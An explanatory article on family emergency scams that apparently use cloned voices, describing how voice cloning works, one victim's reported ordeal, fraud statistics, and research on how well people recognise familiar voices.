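# Why familiarity fails to protect people from cloned voices of relatives

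## How a family emergency call with a cloned voice works

A family emergency scam is a telephone fraud in which the caller poses as a relative in trouble, or as someone acting for or holding that relative, and asks for money quickly. Police often call it the grandparent scam, after its best-known version, in which the caller claims to be a grandson who is at a police station and needs bail. Before voice cloning, callers relied on a bad line, sobbing and the listener's readiness to supply a name. Now they can also use a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person and is generated from recordings of that person.

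Whether a mother is the hardest person to fool with a copy of her daughter's voice depends partly on how good the copy is, how much of it she hears, and what else is happening on the call. Most people would guess that she is, since she knows the original so well.

### From a recording to a copy of the voice

Cloning starts with a recording of the target. In the usual method, which *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes, a program called a speaker encoder first turns the recording into a speaker embedding. This is a list of numbers that summarises what stays the same in a voice whatever the person is saying, such as its timbre. Developers train these encoders on many speakers, until two clips of one person give similar lists and clips of different people give dissimilar ones. Because the embedding doesn't contain the words spoken, a fraudster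 can use a recording of a birthday toast and doesn't need one of the relative crying for help. Some newer systems skip the embedding and use the clip itself as a prompt, which they continue in the same voice.

The fraudster can then produce the speech in one of two ways. The first is to type what the relative should say. Software converts the text into a sequence of speech sounds, and an acoustic model uses the embedding to predict how that voice would produce them. The model typically outputs a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Another program, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into audible sound.

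He can also speak the lines himself and use voice conversion. One program extracts the content of his speech, another tracks his pitch, and a third combines both with the relative's embedding. The vocoder again produces the sound. Sun and colleagues use "cloning" only for the typed method, but both methods produce a voice clone as defined above.

A fraudster who generates speech from typed text can prepare several clips before the call and play the best one at the right moment, but cannot use a finished clip to answer a question. Live conversion lets the fraudster answer by changing their voice as they speak. Because the pitch comes from the person speaking, some of a fraudster's acted distress can carry over into the cloned voice. TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* repeats the story of a man who got a call from someone posing as his wife, who said she had forgotten her wallet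 and needed a credit card to pay for gas. His wife was at home with him, and she drives an electric car. He noticed an odd cadence but thought the replies came too fast for generated speech, so he suspected a live voice filter. He had not recorded the call, so nobody can confirm which method the caller used.

Current voice cloning systems need very little audio. Early systems required a large database of recordings from one speaker, built afresh for each new voice. Later systems adapted to a new speaker from a handful of utterances, and Sun and colleagues credit models such as VALL-E, from 2023, with cloning a voice from just a few seconds of audio. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports that in tests by the security company McAfee, a three-second clip produced a clone with an 85% match to the speaker. That figure measures how similar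 the two voices are, not the share of relatives who would fall for the clone. McAfee also sells protection against scams, so the result is best taken as a sign of how short the sample can be.

According to Sun and colleagues, models that clone a voice from a short sample remain sensitive to noisy recordings and often need more material for strong accents or unusual intonation. The models also tend to drift towards an average speaker, losing some of the individual traits that a family would seem to know best.

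Voice cloning tools are easy to get. Arshad cites a March 2025 Consumer Reports assessment of six voice cloning products. Four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) let the researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio. The only safeguard was a box they had to tick to say they had the legal right to do so. The makers of the other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had taken steps to make cloning without consent harder.

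### One call, from the first ring to the last payment

On 14 May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro, a Navy veteran in Martinez, California, received a call that went through nearly every stage of the fraud. *The Worst Day of My Life* (Del Mastro, 2026), her written account to a US Senate committee, describes the five and a half hours after the phone rang.

Before calling, the fraudster collects a sample of the relative's voice and a few facts about the family. Erin West of the anti-scam group Operation Shamrock told Quigley (2026), in *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI*, that the audio often comes from social media or phone calls. Public profiles and friend lists can show who is related to whom, and the security company Bitdefender counts them among scammers' resources in *Americans lost $3.5 billion to imposter scams last year*.

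Caller ID spoofing makes a call display a number other than the one it comes from. It is possible because the calling side supplies the number, and some internet calling services let the customer fill it in. A fraudster can show a local number or even the relative's own. Del Mastro saw a number with her own area code and no name. The caller may have spoofed it or rented a local line, which would have looked the same to her. She later texted him photographs of her payment receipts. A text sent to a spoofed number goes to that number's real owner, so he probably controlled at least one working line.

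A man asked the mother who she was, said he had her daughter, and asked whether the daughter had panic attacks. Only then did the mother hear the voice, crying, panicking and apologizing to her. "IT WAS HER VOICE", she wrote. She heard only a few words before the man came back on the line. He may have read about panic attacks somewhere or guessed, but either way his question led her to expect her daughter's voice in a panic.

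The call depends on this handover. The cloned voice says just enough for the listener to recognise the relative, and a stranger, whose voice doesn't need to be cloned, does the rest of the talking. In Del Mastro's case, the stranger claimed to speak for a drug cartel. He said that her daughter Sarah had witnessed a cocaine deal, that his boss had ordered him to take her, and that the price was $20,000. 101 More FM, a local radio station, reports that police in Ontario warn about a milder version, in which the caller claims to be a law enforcement officer or the relative and asks for money for bail, legal fees or a fine.

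The caller then tries to keep the victim from telling anyone else. Callers often tell victims in Ontario that there is a gag order, which gives the victims a respectable reason not to call the rest of the family. Del Mastro's caller threatened her instead. He told her to bring a charger, because if they lost touch she would not see her daughter again. She mouthed "she's been kidnapped!" to her husband and left the house. Inside the shops, the man ordered her to stay silent and keep the line open so he could hear everything.

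The four payments were small compared with the first demand. She sent $2,000 to Mexico by money transfer from a Walmart. The man said that something was wrong with the transfer and told her to send it again. She could not afford to, so he settled for another $500. When she locked her keys in the car, her husband came to fetch her and was drawn in too, sending $1,700. About four hours into the call, the voice came back for one sentence, to say that she was sorry and loved her mother. Then a second, harsher man took over as the enforcer. He wanted $2,000 more but accepted the $1,200 they still had. The payments totaled $5,400, all of which could be collected in cash within minutes. Fraudsters choose such payment methods because they are fast and hard to reverse. Among older Americans who reported paying someone posing as family or a friend in 2024, the most frequent method was the gift card,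 according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025).

Finally, the man said Sarah was free and waiting at the entrance of a Walmart. She was not there. Del Mastro called her, and she answered quietly from work, where she had been all day.

Del Mastro told Good Morning America (*Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*, 2026) that she is usually very good in a crisis and had "totally, totally believed" the man. She heard the voice twice during the call, for perhaps two dozen words in total, nearly all spoken through tears.

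The source of that voice is less certain than the headlines suggest. Quigley reported as fact that the scammers had used AI, while Good Morning America wrote "suspected AI". Del Mastro testified that the voice was her daughter's but did not say how anyone made it. A clone is a reasonable guess because voices are easy to clone, but the caller could also have been a stranger sobbing a few words to a mother already primed for a panic attack. People disagree about whether this fraud needs a clone.

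### What the official figures count

The statistics are similarly uncertain. The FTC (2026) put reported losses to imposter scams in the United States at $3.5 billion in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure. There were more than a million reports, according to an FTC consumer alert (2026). But the category includes anyone who pretends to be someone else. Fake businesses took nearly $1 billion and fake government officials about $920 million, together more than half of the total. The FTC's announcement does not give a separate figure for fake relatives.

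The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes reports from victims, singled out "distress scams" in its 2025 figures. In these scams, criminals use a cloned voice to imitate a family member in an emergency. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts the losses at more than $5 million, well under one per cent of the $893 million in losses that the FBI linked to AI. AARP, the American organisation for older people, also reports the same total.

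People reported losing at least five million dollars to cloned-voice fraud, but that figure is a poor guide to how much of it there is. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes the FBI's AI figures as losses in complaints that cite or refer to AI, so they can miss a case if the victim never suspected a clone. They can also include cases that involved no clone, since someone who has read about cloning may blame it for an ordinary impostor who sobs convincingly. Without a recording, an expert has nothing to examine afterwards, and the complaint records what the victim believed.

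Most fraud victims never file a complaint. The FTC's 2025 report on older adults cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims had gone to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The FTC estimates that fraud of all kinds cost older Americans between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024, compared with $2.4 billion reported. The wide range reflects how little is known about the true cost. Surveys can include victims who never reported a scam by asking people directly. Gallup (2026), polling more than 5,100 adults with the Stop Scams Alliance, estimated that scams took about $68 billion from 15 million Americans in 2025, compared with about $16 billion reported to the FTC. Arshad notes that respondents said AI or a deepfake played a part in 12% of the scams, a figure that covers every type of scam, and adds that victims do not always realise when AI was involved.

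Canada counts emergency scams as a separate type of fraud, whether or not they involve a cloned voice. Sarnia News Today's *Losses due to Grandparent and Emergency scams expected to top last year* (2023) reports national losses of C$9.4 million in 2022 and C$9.2 million in the first six months of 2023. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Top 10 frauds in 2025* (2026) ranks frauds by number of reports and does not list emergency scams. Relationship fraud ranked tenth with 1,093 reports, so emergency scams must have had fewer, out of more than 112,000 reports in total.

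The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre estimates in *Fraud Trends* (2026) that only 5% to 10% of fraud is reported to it. If unreported emergency scams cost their victims as much on average as reported ones, the true loss for 2022 was between C$94 million and C$188 million. That assumption is doubtful, because people who lose a lot may be more likely to report it. On any of these estimates, emergency scams account for a small share of total fraud losses but do severe harm to the households they reach.

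### Two ways of being wrong

Whether the voice is real or cloned, the person who answers the phone has to decide if the caller is her relative. She can mistake a fraudster for her relative and lose money, or she can turn away a relative who really is stranded, hurt or under arrest. Advice about scams focuses on the first mistake, but a test of how well people judge voices has to measure both, with a separate number for each.

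The hit rate is the share of true cases that a listener or a system flags. The false alarm rate is the share of the other cases that it flags by mistake. Here a true case is a fraudulent call. Suppose that over the years a father takes twenty urgent calls for money, two from fraudsters and eighteen from his children. If he becomes suspicious at one of the two fraudulent calls, his hit rate is 50%. That sounds like some protection, until it turns out that he was also suspicious at nine of the eighteen real ones. His false alarm rate is then 50% as well, and he would have done as well by tossing a coin. A father who distrusts every call has a perfect hit rate and is no use to his children. Only the gap between the two rates shows that he can hear a difference. (Some experiments on voice recognition turn the case round and score a hit when the listener correctly accepts the real person, so it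 always matters what a given study was asking people to flag.)

Refusing a genuine call would do more harm than paying a fake one, and the caller's story is built to widen the difference. If Del Mastro had valued the harm of abandoning her daughter at $1 million, which is surely too low, and had believed that paying $5,400 would prevent it, paying would have been the better bet whenever the chance that the call was genuine exceeded about 0.5%. She could have been 99% sure that the voice was fake and still have had reason to pay, so being better at recognizing fake voices would not have helped her much. This calculation holds only if paying and refusing were her only choices. Phoning Sarah at work would have cost nothing, but the caller spent five and a half hours preventing it.

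## How people recognise a voice they know well

Deborah Del Mastro recognised her daughter's voice from only a few tearful words. Recognising someone feels effortless, but a person's voice changes from one hour to the next. The listener has to ignore most of this variation while still noticing differences that would indicate another speaker.

### Why no one sounds the same twice

A voice begins as a buzz from the vocal folds, two bands of tissue in the larynx. The faster they vibrate, the higher the pitch. The buzz travels through the vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nose), which strengthens some frequencies, called formants, and weakens others. A longer vocal tract has lower formants, which is one reason adults sound different from children. Because pitch and formants both depend on anatomy, they help a listener tell one speaker from another.

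One person's voice varies from one occasion to another, as Lavan, Burton and colleagues (2019) explain in *Flexible voices*. People raise their pitch and stretch their vowels to be heard over noise. When they whisper, their vocal folds stop vibrating, so the voice has no pitch. They talk to toddlers and dogs at a higher pitch than they use with adults, and they read aloud and chat at different speeds. Other changes are involuntary. A cold, a sleepless night or years of smoking will alter a voice, and pitch rises as emotion intensifies. In old age, women's voices typically get lower and men's get higher. Researchers call these differences within-speaker variability, and a frightened daughter on the telephone would show several of them at once.

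Kreiman, Park, Keating and Alwan tried to measure how much one person's voice varies in 2015. They recorded people in several sessions, speaking neutrally, positively, negatively and to pets, and calculated how much the recordings differed acoustically. Recordings of the same speaker differed a lot, though no more than recordings of different speakers did. The samples came from a laboratory, so it is unclear how well they match the range of a voice in daily life.

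Recognising a voice involves two skills, which psychologists call telling together and telling apart. Telling together means hearing that a shout, a mumble and a giggle all come from one person. Telling apart means hearing that two similar voices belong to different people. A father who is bad at telling together may hang up on his daughter because she has a cold. If he is bad at telling apart, he may send money to a stranger who sounds like her. For a long time researchers mostly studied telling apart. They played listeners the same neutral sentences from a single recording session, which removed nearly all the variation that makes telling together hard.

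### Sorting recordings into people

A voice-sorting experiment tests whether listeners can both group recordings of the same person and tell different people apart. Listeners drag short recordings on a screen into piles, one for each person they think they hear, without knowing how many speakers there are. They can make two kinds of error: splitting one speaker across several piles or merging two speakers into one.

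Lavan and colleagues describe one such experiment, in which Lavan, Burston and Garrido used 30 clips, each about three seconds long, of two characters from a television series. Listeners who had never watched the series thought they heard between four and nine people, while viewers of the series heard three or four. People new to the voices mostly erred by hearing one character as several people, and less often by mistaking the two characters for the same person. To someone who doesn't know a voice, its ordinary variation can sound like a change of speaker.

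In *Sorting Through the Impact of Familiarity when Processing Vocal Identity*, Stevenage, Symons and colleagues compared 20 listeners who knew the speakers in person, as students or colleagues, with 23 who had never met them. The speakers were three women who taught psychology at a British university. Each read from the children's book *Mr Tickle*, and the researchers cut the readings into 52 clips, mostly a few seconds long, which listeners sorted into piles by speaker. The acquaintances heard 3.20 speakers on average and misplaced one clip, while the strangers heard 6.87 and misplaced about ten. Eleven of the acquaintances sorted every clip correctly, and none of the strangers did. The acquaintances were also more confident in their answers, at 5.7 on a seven-point scale against 3.6 for the strangers.

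Familiarity helped listeners tell different speakers apart as well as recognise when clips came from the same speaker. Before sorting the clips, the listeners who knew the speakers had rated how well they knew 18 members of staff, including the three speakers, from names and photographs. This probably helped by bringing the right people to mind. Knowing a voice still did not prevent mistakes. One clip was unusually high-pitched for the woman who read it, and Stevenage, another of the three speakers, mistook it for her own voice when she first heard it.

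Knowing a speaker's accent can also help a listener recognise the voice. Njie, Lavan and McGettigan (2022), in *Talker and accent familiarity yield advantages for voice identity perception*, asked 126 people to sort 30 clips of two characters from *Derry Girls*, a comedy set in Northern Ireland, by speaker. Some had watched the show and some had not, and each group included people from Northern Ireland and people from the south and east of England. Familiarity with either the characters or the accent improved the sorting, but familiarity with the characters had a larger and more consistent effect.

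These benefits shrink when a speaker makes a sound that the listener has rarely heard from them. In a 2016 experiment by Lavan, Scott and McGettigan, students heard pairs of sounds, such as a string of vowels and a laugh, and judged whether both came from one person. Students who had attended the speakers' lectures did better overall than those who had not, but switching from vowels to laughter reduced both groups' accuracy equally. Hearing the speakers lecture had taught students little about how they laughed. In a 1999 study by Wagner and Köster, people did little better than chance at recognising familiar speakers who used a falsetto, even with about 15 seconds to listen. Parents have heard their children cry many times, but may not have heard them do it for years once they are grown.

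### What the listener stores

To recognise a voice, a listener must have stored something to compare it with. *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices* (Lavan and McGettigan, 2023) reviews the main theories about what that is. Belin and colleagues proposed the best-known one, in which the brain first analyses the sound and then handles words, emotion and identity along three partly separate routes. The identity route ends in a set of "voice recognition units", one for each person the listener knows, and each unit is activated by that person's voice. The theory does not explain how a voice is matched to its unit.

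Lavner and colleagues proposed in 2001 that a listener builds up an average voice, or prototype, from all the voices she has heard. In their account, when someone speaks, her brain works out how the voice differs from this average. It might be slightly higher, for example, with formants closer together. Her brain then compares these differences with the stored pattern for each person she knows. If the distance to a stored pattern is below a threshold, she recognises that person. Otherwise, her brain moves on to the next.

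Let *v* be the features of the voice on the line, *p* the average voice, and *r* the mother's stored pattern of how her daughter's voice differs from that average. On this account, the mother recognises her daughter when the distance *d* = |(*v* − *p*) − *r*| is smaller than a threshold *t*, so another voice that meets this condition would fool her.

*Norm-Based Coding of Voice Identity in Human Auditory Cortex* (Latinus, McAleer and colleagues, 2013) provides evidence that the brain compares voices with an average. The researchers recorded 32 men and 32 women saying "had" and measured each recording's pitch, the spacing of its formants and how smooth or noisy it was. They also blended the recordings into an average male voice and an average female voice. The further a voice was from the average for its sex, the more distinctive it sounded to listeners, and distance accounted for 53% of the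 variation in their ratings. Voices further from the average also produced stronger responses in the parts of the brain that respond to voices. The pattern held for new listeners and a new word, "hello". In a third experiment, voices altered to be further from the average produced a stronger response than voices moved towards it by the same amount.

These voices all belonged to strangers, and each said a single word, so the result may not apply to a relative speaking in full sentences. Lavan and McGettigan also doubt that recognition needs an average. A woman's voice that is very far from the female average may be easier to identify, but it is harder to recognise as female. It is unclear how many averages a listener would need and how she would choose between them. Lavan and McGettigan suggest a simpler process, in which the brain compares the features of the voice directly with the stored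 features of the person.

The choice between the two theories matters less than it seems for a fraudulent call. If there is one fixed average, the stored pattern *r* is the daughter's stored voice *s* minus the average, *s* − *p*. Substituting this into the formula cancels *p* and leaves *d* = |*v* − *s*|, which is the direct comparison. In both theories, recognition depends on how close the incoming sound is to what the listener has stored, and neither includes a check on whether a person produced the sound.

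Listeners also seem to form an average of each person's voice. Lavan, Knight and McGettigan (2019) tested this in *Listeners form average-based representations of individual voice identities*. They altered the pitch and apparent vocal tract length in one speaker's recordings to create three different "people", each with a range of versions. Listeners learned each person only from versions around the edge of the range, then judged whether a voice was one they had learned or a new one. They recognised versions from the unheard middle more accurately than versions from the edge they had trained on. The result held for 40 listeners and then for another 50, who trained on ordinary sentences but were tested on speech with every syllable replaced by "na".

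The new voices in that test came from a second speaker, but the researchers had given them much the same pitches and vocal-tract lengths as the learned ones. In the first experiment, listeners were more likely to mistake a new voice for a learned one if its pitch and vocal-tract length were in the middle of the range, matching the learned speaker's average, than if they were at the edge. A stored average makes it easier to accept both the right person and an impostor whose voice is close to that average. These listeners had known the voices only from a short training session, though.

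Averages may work differently for voices that people have known for longer. Fontaine, Love and Latinus (2017), in *Familiarity and Voice Representation*, blended several recordings of the same speaker. The more recordings they blended, the better listeners recognised celebrities. For voices that the same listeners had learned in the laboratory, more blending made recognition worse, which is hard to reconcile with the experiment on the unheard middle. The materials may explain the conflict, since Fontaine and colleagues blended vowels and the other team used whole sentences, but nobody has settled the matter.

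Listeners cannot match a stranger's voice to a person they know. Some neurologists and psychologists have concluded that the brain handles known and unknown voices by separate processes. Their evidence comes from patients with brain injuries. Some could no longer recognise familiar voices but could still judge whether two recordings were of the same stranger, while others had the opposite problem. Lavan and McGettigan point out that patients had to name the familiar voices but compare the unfamiliar ones, so the different tasks may partly explain the results.

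They propose that people use one mechanism for both familiar and unfamiliar voices. A listener who cannot match a voice to a person still matches it, within a fraction of a second, to types such as young, female, Californian or confident. That would help explain how the grandparent scam worked before cloning. A sobbing stranger only had to match a type (young, male, upset), whereas a voice clone can match the individual.

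### Sixteen couples

Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan tested romantic partners, the closest experimental stand-in for close relatives, in *Highly accurate and robust identity perception from personally familiar voices*. The 16 couples had been together for more than five years on average and spoke to each other for about 35 hours a week. The researchers recorded the partners in separate soundproof rooms as they played a spot-the-difference game over headsets and read out lists of sentences.

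One or two weeks later, each person took a series of listening tests online, alone and wearing headphones. They first spent five to ten minutes learning a stranger's voice, called "Anna" or "Adam". They listened to clips, then named the speaker of further clips and were corrected after each mistake. By the end they named this laboratory voice correctly about 81% of the time. All the speakers a listener heard were of the same sex and had a standard southern British accent, so neither sex nor accent gave the partner away.

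In the first test, listeners heard only hesitation sounds such as "um" and "mm", each about 0.6 seconds long. After each sound, they chose whether it came from their partner, the laboratory voice (called Anna or Adam), or a third person whose voice they had heard just once. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Listeners recognised their partner 91.3% of the time, the laboratory voice 64.4% of the time and the third voice 47.2% of the time.

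To check whether the partners simply had memorable voices, Kanber and colleagues played the same recordings to a control group, who learned each partner's voice from scratch as if it were another laboratory voice. The control group was right 62.7% of the time, about the same as for Anna and Adam. So the gap of nearly 30 points between partners and controls came from years of listening, and it appeared even with a single "um".

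The second test used whole sentences in which the researchers had altered the two main cues to a speaker's anatomy. They shifted pitch by two or four semitones, and the apparent length of the vocal tract by one or two. A semitone is a twelfth of an octave, and a rise of four semitones increases pitch by about 26%. They always shifted the two cues together, so that a voice sounded either lower and from a larger speaker, or higher and from a smaller one. There were five levels of alteration, including none.

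Listeners recognised their partner's unaltered voice 98.9% of the time. At the worst step this fell to 58.6%, with an average of 79.5% over all five. The laboratory voice ranged from 43.9% to 71.2%, with an average of 56.0%. Partners remained easier to recognise than the laboratory voice at every step, perhaps because listeners could still use the accent, rhythm and pronunciation that the shifts had left alone. But each extra step also cost them significantly, whereas most steps made no clear difference to the laboratory voice. (Part of the reason is that recognition of the partner had further to fall.)

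As the shift increased, listeners more often attributed their own partner's sentences to one of the other two people, but they hardly ever made the opposite mistake. With unaltered voices, they mistook the laboratory voice for their partner's 0.3% of the time and never mistook the third voice for it. With the largest shifts, the figures were 3.9% and 1.1%.

Kanber and colleagues call recognition of a partner "more conservative", meaning that the listener has a precise idea of how the partner sounds and rejects anything too far from it, even if it really is the partner. In the formula, the threshold *t* is tight. The researchers compare this with a study in which people looked at blends of a stranger's face and the face of someone they knew. They saw a blend as the person they knew only if it contained at least 60% of that person's face.

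On a suspicious call, a conservative listener is more likely to doubt a real relative than to accept a stranger, and that mistake is safer for her money. But the strangers in this experiment had ordinary voices of the right sex and accent, and were not trying to sound like anyone's partner. The low rate at which listeners accepted them shows that a random caller would struggle to pass as a husband or wife. The experiment did not measure how often listeners would accept a caller who had copied the partner's voice.

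The test was also easier than recognising a voice on the telephone. The listeners had good recordings, headphones and a reminder of their partner's voice just beforehand, and they knew that the partner would be one of three possible answers. The oldest was 37, so the study doesn't show how well an 80-year-old grandmother would do. She may also speak to her grandson for ten minutes a week rather than 35 hours. Kanber and colleagues treat familiarity as a matter of degree that depends on how much of a voice someone has heard and in how many situations, and a grandmother may know her grandson's voice less well than these listeners knew their partners' voices.

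Knowing the voice also didn't help in a third test, in which listeners had to pick out a colour and a number from sentences spoken over the babble of four other people. They got 79.3% right when their partner was speaking and 79.0% when a stranger was. Several earlier studies had found that a familiar voice is easier to understand in noise, and the researchers suspect that their test may have been too easy to show this effect.

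### Inside the scanner

In a later study, *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain*, Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) scanned 26 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. Each listener heard clips of two to three seconds from someone they knew, a voice they had learned in two training sessions, and a new voice. This time the familiar people included friends and colleagues as well as partners. Half of the listeners spoke to their familiar person for less than four and a half hours a week, and one for only half an hour.

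During the scan, listeners still recognised the person they knew 98.9% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the trained voice and 85.4% for the new voice. They had recognised the trained voice 96.0% of the time in a refresher session just before the scan, but it became harder to recognise when they heard fresh clips of it alongside the new voice in a noisy scanner. Near-perfect recognition of a familiar person therefore doesn't require living together, at least when listeners hear a few seconds of calm, clear speech and know who the candidates are.

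The researchers had predicted that the brain would respond similarly to different clips of a familiar person. This would fit a theory that the brain strips away the variation in a voice until only the identity is left. To test the prediction, they recorded the pattern of activity each of the 24 clips produced in small patches of the brain, then calculated how much each pair of patterns differed, allowing for differences in the sounds themselves.

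Instead, clips of the familiar voice produced patterns that differed more from one another than clips of the trained voice or the new one did. People who know a voice well seem to store more detail about how it varies, perhaps in addition to an average version of it. The researchers suggest that a listener may also pick up more from each remark about the speaker's mood or intentions. This is plausible, but they did not design the study to show what information the patterns contain, and each listener heard only one voice at each level of familiarity.

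### From an altered voice to a cloned one

None of these experiments used a voice clone, so applying their results to a fraudulent call is an inference. Fine tuning to a familiar voice should protect a listener against a rough imitation. A stranger who sounds similar, or a clone that gets the pitch or formants badly wrong, will usually differ too much from the remembered voice to be mistaken for it.

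Even an imitation that sounds noticeably wrong can pass as a familiar voice. The altered sentences in the couples experiment were, in effect, flawed copies, with the partner's own accent, timing and pronunciation but the wrong pitch and vocal tract. Listeners accepted them as the partner 87.1% of the time when the shifts were smaller and 62.2% of the time when they were larger. Listeners had only three answers to choose from, so some may have picked the partner as the least bad option.

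A good clone should fool even a listener who knows the voice well, because it reproduces the cues that the listener relies on. If people recognise a voice by how closely it matches one stored in memory, a close enough copy will be accepted, however strict the listener's threshold. Years of familiarity make that memory more exact, but cloning software is designed to reproduce the same voice. The software's speaker embedding, a numerical summary of a voice, does much the same job as the listener's stored average, though it may include features that no listener notices and miss some that a mother would.

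The best reason to think that close relatives might still have an advantage is that they may store how a voice varies as well as its average. They might then notice when a copy has the right timbre but the wrong laugh, or pauses where the real person never would. A fraudster who has cloned a daughter's voice from a birthday toast has no recording of her crying, so the software has to estimate how that would sound. Experiments that play people clones of someone they know have produced conflicting results on how much knowing the voice helps.

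Knowing a voice well could also help the fraudster. Telling together is the skill of recognising that a voice belongs to the same person even when it sounds different, and people who know someone well have years of practice at it. The couples heard calm sentences and had no reason to expect a partner to sound odd. Del Mastro was already expecting panic, so if the voice was too high or broke in the wrong places, she could attribute that to panic.

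## How often listeners misidentify real voices

Listeners also misidentify real voices, and how often they do so is the baseline for judging experiments with cloned ones.

Fraudsters depend on listeners mistaking a stranger for someone they know, and the older experiments provide less data on this mistake than on any other.

### Friends and relatives

*The Ability of Listeners to Identify Voices* (Ladefoged and Ladefoged, 1980) describes an experiment in which the only listener was Peter Ladefoged, a leading phonetician of his day. He heard 52 people, 29 of whom he knew, in samples of three lengths. From the word "hello" he recognised nine of the 29, or 31%. He did not recognise his own mother, although the recording was good. After hearing her read aloud for 30 seconds, he could say only that she was possibly his mother.

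One listener is too few to generalise from, but a phonetician can hardly have failed for lack of skill. He lacked context, since any of 52 people might have been speaking and nobody had told him to expect his mother. When a daughter rings on a Sunday evening and says "Hi, Mum", her mother can tell who it is from the timing and the words, without relying on the sound of her voice.

Acquaintances do much better when they have fewer people to choose from. Hollien, Majewski and Doherty (1982), in *Perceptual identification of voices under normal, stress and disguise speaking conditions*, recorded ten men speaking normally, under stress and in disguised voices. People who knew the men identified them 98% of the time from normal speech and 79% of the time from disguised speech. Among listeners who had learned the voices in training, even the most competent did significantly worse than the acquaintances,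 and the least competent did about as badly as people who neither knew the men nor understood English.

Listeners still make errors a few per cent of the time, even in easy conditions. In 1995 Rose and Duncan tested listeners on familiar people who sounded alike. The listeners were wrong 5% of the time when judging whether two recordings came from the same person, and 7% of the time when naming the speaker.

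Foulkes and Barron (2000) came closer to the conditions of a phone call than any of these experiments in *Telephone speaker recognition amongst members of a close social network*. They tested ten male university friends who had shared accommodation for two years. The friends and two outsiders each left a scripted message on an answering machine from a mobile phone. The friends then heard 8 to 10 seconds of each message and tried to name the speaker. The test was open, meaning that the speaker might be someone they didn't know.

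Listeners varied widely in accuracy. They easily identified some of the friends but consistently got several others wrong, and one man did not recognise his own voice. People hear their own voice partly through the bones of the skull, so a recording sounds odd to them. Listeners also sometimes mistook each of the two outsiders for one of the friends, although neither man was trying to sound like anyone else.

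The partners whom Kanber and colleagues tested almost never accepted a stranger's unaltered voice. One reason for the difference from the answering-machine test may be that each partner had a single familiar person in mind, whereas an outsider in that test could pass for any of ten. The number of candidates also matters in the grandparent scam, because a caller who opens with "Grandma, it's me" could be any of her grandsons. If a stranger has a 2% chance of sounding enough like any particular grandson to be accepted, and the resemblances are independent, a grandmother with five grandsons has a 1 − 0.98⁵ chance, or nearly 10%, of mistaking him for one of them.

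Grandsons in one family probably sound somewhat alike, so the true increase would be smaller. Kushner and Bickley (1995), in *Analysis and perception of voice similarities among family members*, recorded nine people, eight of whom had a relative in the group. Voices within a family were highly similar, both in acoustic measurements and to listeners who did not know the speakers. In a 1973 experiment by Rosenberg, listeners mistook one man for his twin brother 96% of the time. Even people who know the speakers make mistakes, as members of McClelland's own family did when she asked them in 2008 to identify one another's voices.

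Foulkes and Barron found that listeners were best at identifying friends who had a distinctive regional accent or other quirks of speech, or whose pitch was unusually high or low. This fits the brain-imaging finding that voices further from the average sound more distinctive. A grandson with an ordinary voice is harder for his grandmother to recognise, and a stranger is more likely to sound like him.

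### How length, telephone sound and distress change the error rate

In *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that a voice is a fixed mark like a fingerprint, and argue that a high recognition score holds only for the conditions in which researchers measured it. An emergency call combines short speech, telephone sound and a distressed speaker, which researchers have studied separately.

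In research reported in PsyPost's *Machines have nothing on mum when it comes to listening* (2015), Plante-Hébert found that listeners could not identify a speaker from very short utterances, however well they knew the person. With four syllables or more, such as "merci beaucoup", they identified very familiar voices almost every time. The couples did well even with a single "um", though they had only three people to choose from.

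When a voice sample is too short, listeners are more likely to name no one than to name the wrong person. In an open test with the three-syllable Hebrew greeting *boker tov* ("good morning"), listeners identified the speaker in 216 of 360 trials (60%) when any of 28 people might have been speaking. Apart from three cases in which they confused particular speakers, they erred by failing to name anyone. Stevenage and colleagues note that voices are more likely than faces to leave people with a sense of knowing someone they cannot place. Such a listener gives no answer in an experiment, but on a fraudulent call, the caller can supply the name or wait for the listener to do it.

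An ordinary telephone line removes the lowest and highest frequencies of a voice. In a 2015 study by McDougall, Nolan and Hudson, listeners heard a stranger and later tried to pick out his voice from several. At least 76% chose correctly when the sound quality was the same both times. The figure fell to 60% when they first heard him in studio quality and then had to find him among telephone recordings, and to 32% when the order was reversed. *Identification by voice*, in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, also warns that people who hear a poor recording before a clear one are more likely to make a wrong identification.

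The change in sound quality hurt recognition more than the telephone itself did. That should reassure a mother who has spoken to her daughter by phone for years, because she knows how her daughter sounds on a call. The university friends had lived together and presumably knew each other's voices mostly from talking in person, which may be one reason they did badly with answering-machine messages. A grandmother who usually sees her grandson at family lunches is in much the same position.

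People can tell strangers apart over the telephone fairly well when the line stays the same. In *Human vs. Machine Speaker Identification with Telephone Speech*, Schmidt-Nielsen and Crystal tested panels of listeners on three-second samples from telephone conversations. When the calls came from the same number, the panels had an equal error rate of 8%. This means that, with the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, they failed to recognize 8% of true matches and accepted 8% of false ones. But the panels pooled several people's judgements, which evens out individual mistakes, while a mother answering the phone has to judge alone.

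The evidence on distress is mixed. In the experiment with ten men, Hollien and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how accurately listeners identified speakers from normal and stressed speech. But a laboratory can induce only limited stress, and a man speaking tensely may sound more like himself than one sobbing.

Experiments with strangers' voices mostly suggest that a change in emotional tone makes a voice harder to identify. *How many voices did you hear* (Lavan, Burston and Garrido, 2019) cites two that found this. In one of them, Read and Craik (1995) found that people could not reliably recognise a speaker from under four seconds of emotional speech if they had first heard him talk conversationally, or the reverse. Del Mastro heard her daughter's supposed voice in roughly these conditions. She had only a few tearful words to compare with mostly calmer conversation,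 though she had years of that conversation to draw on.

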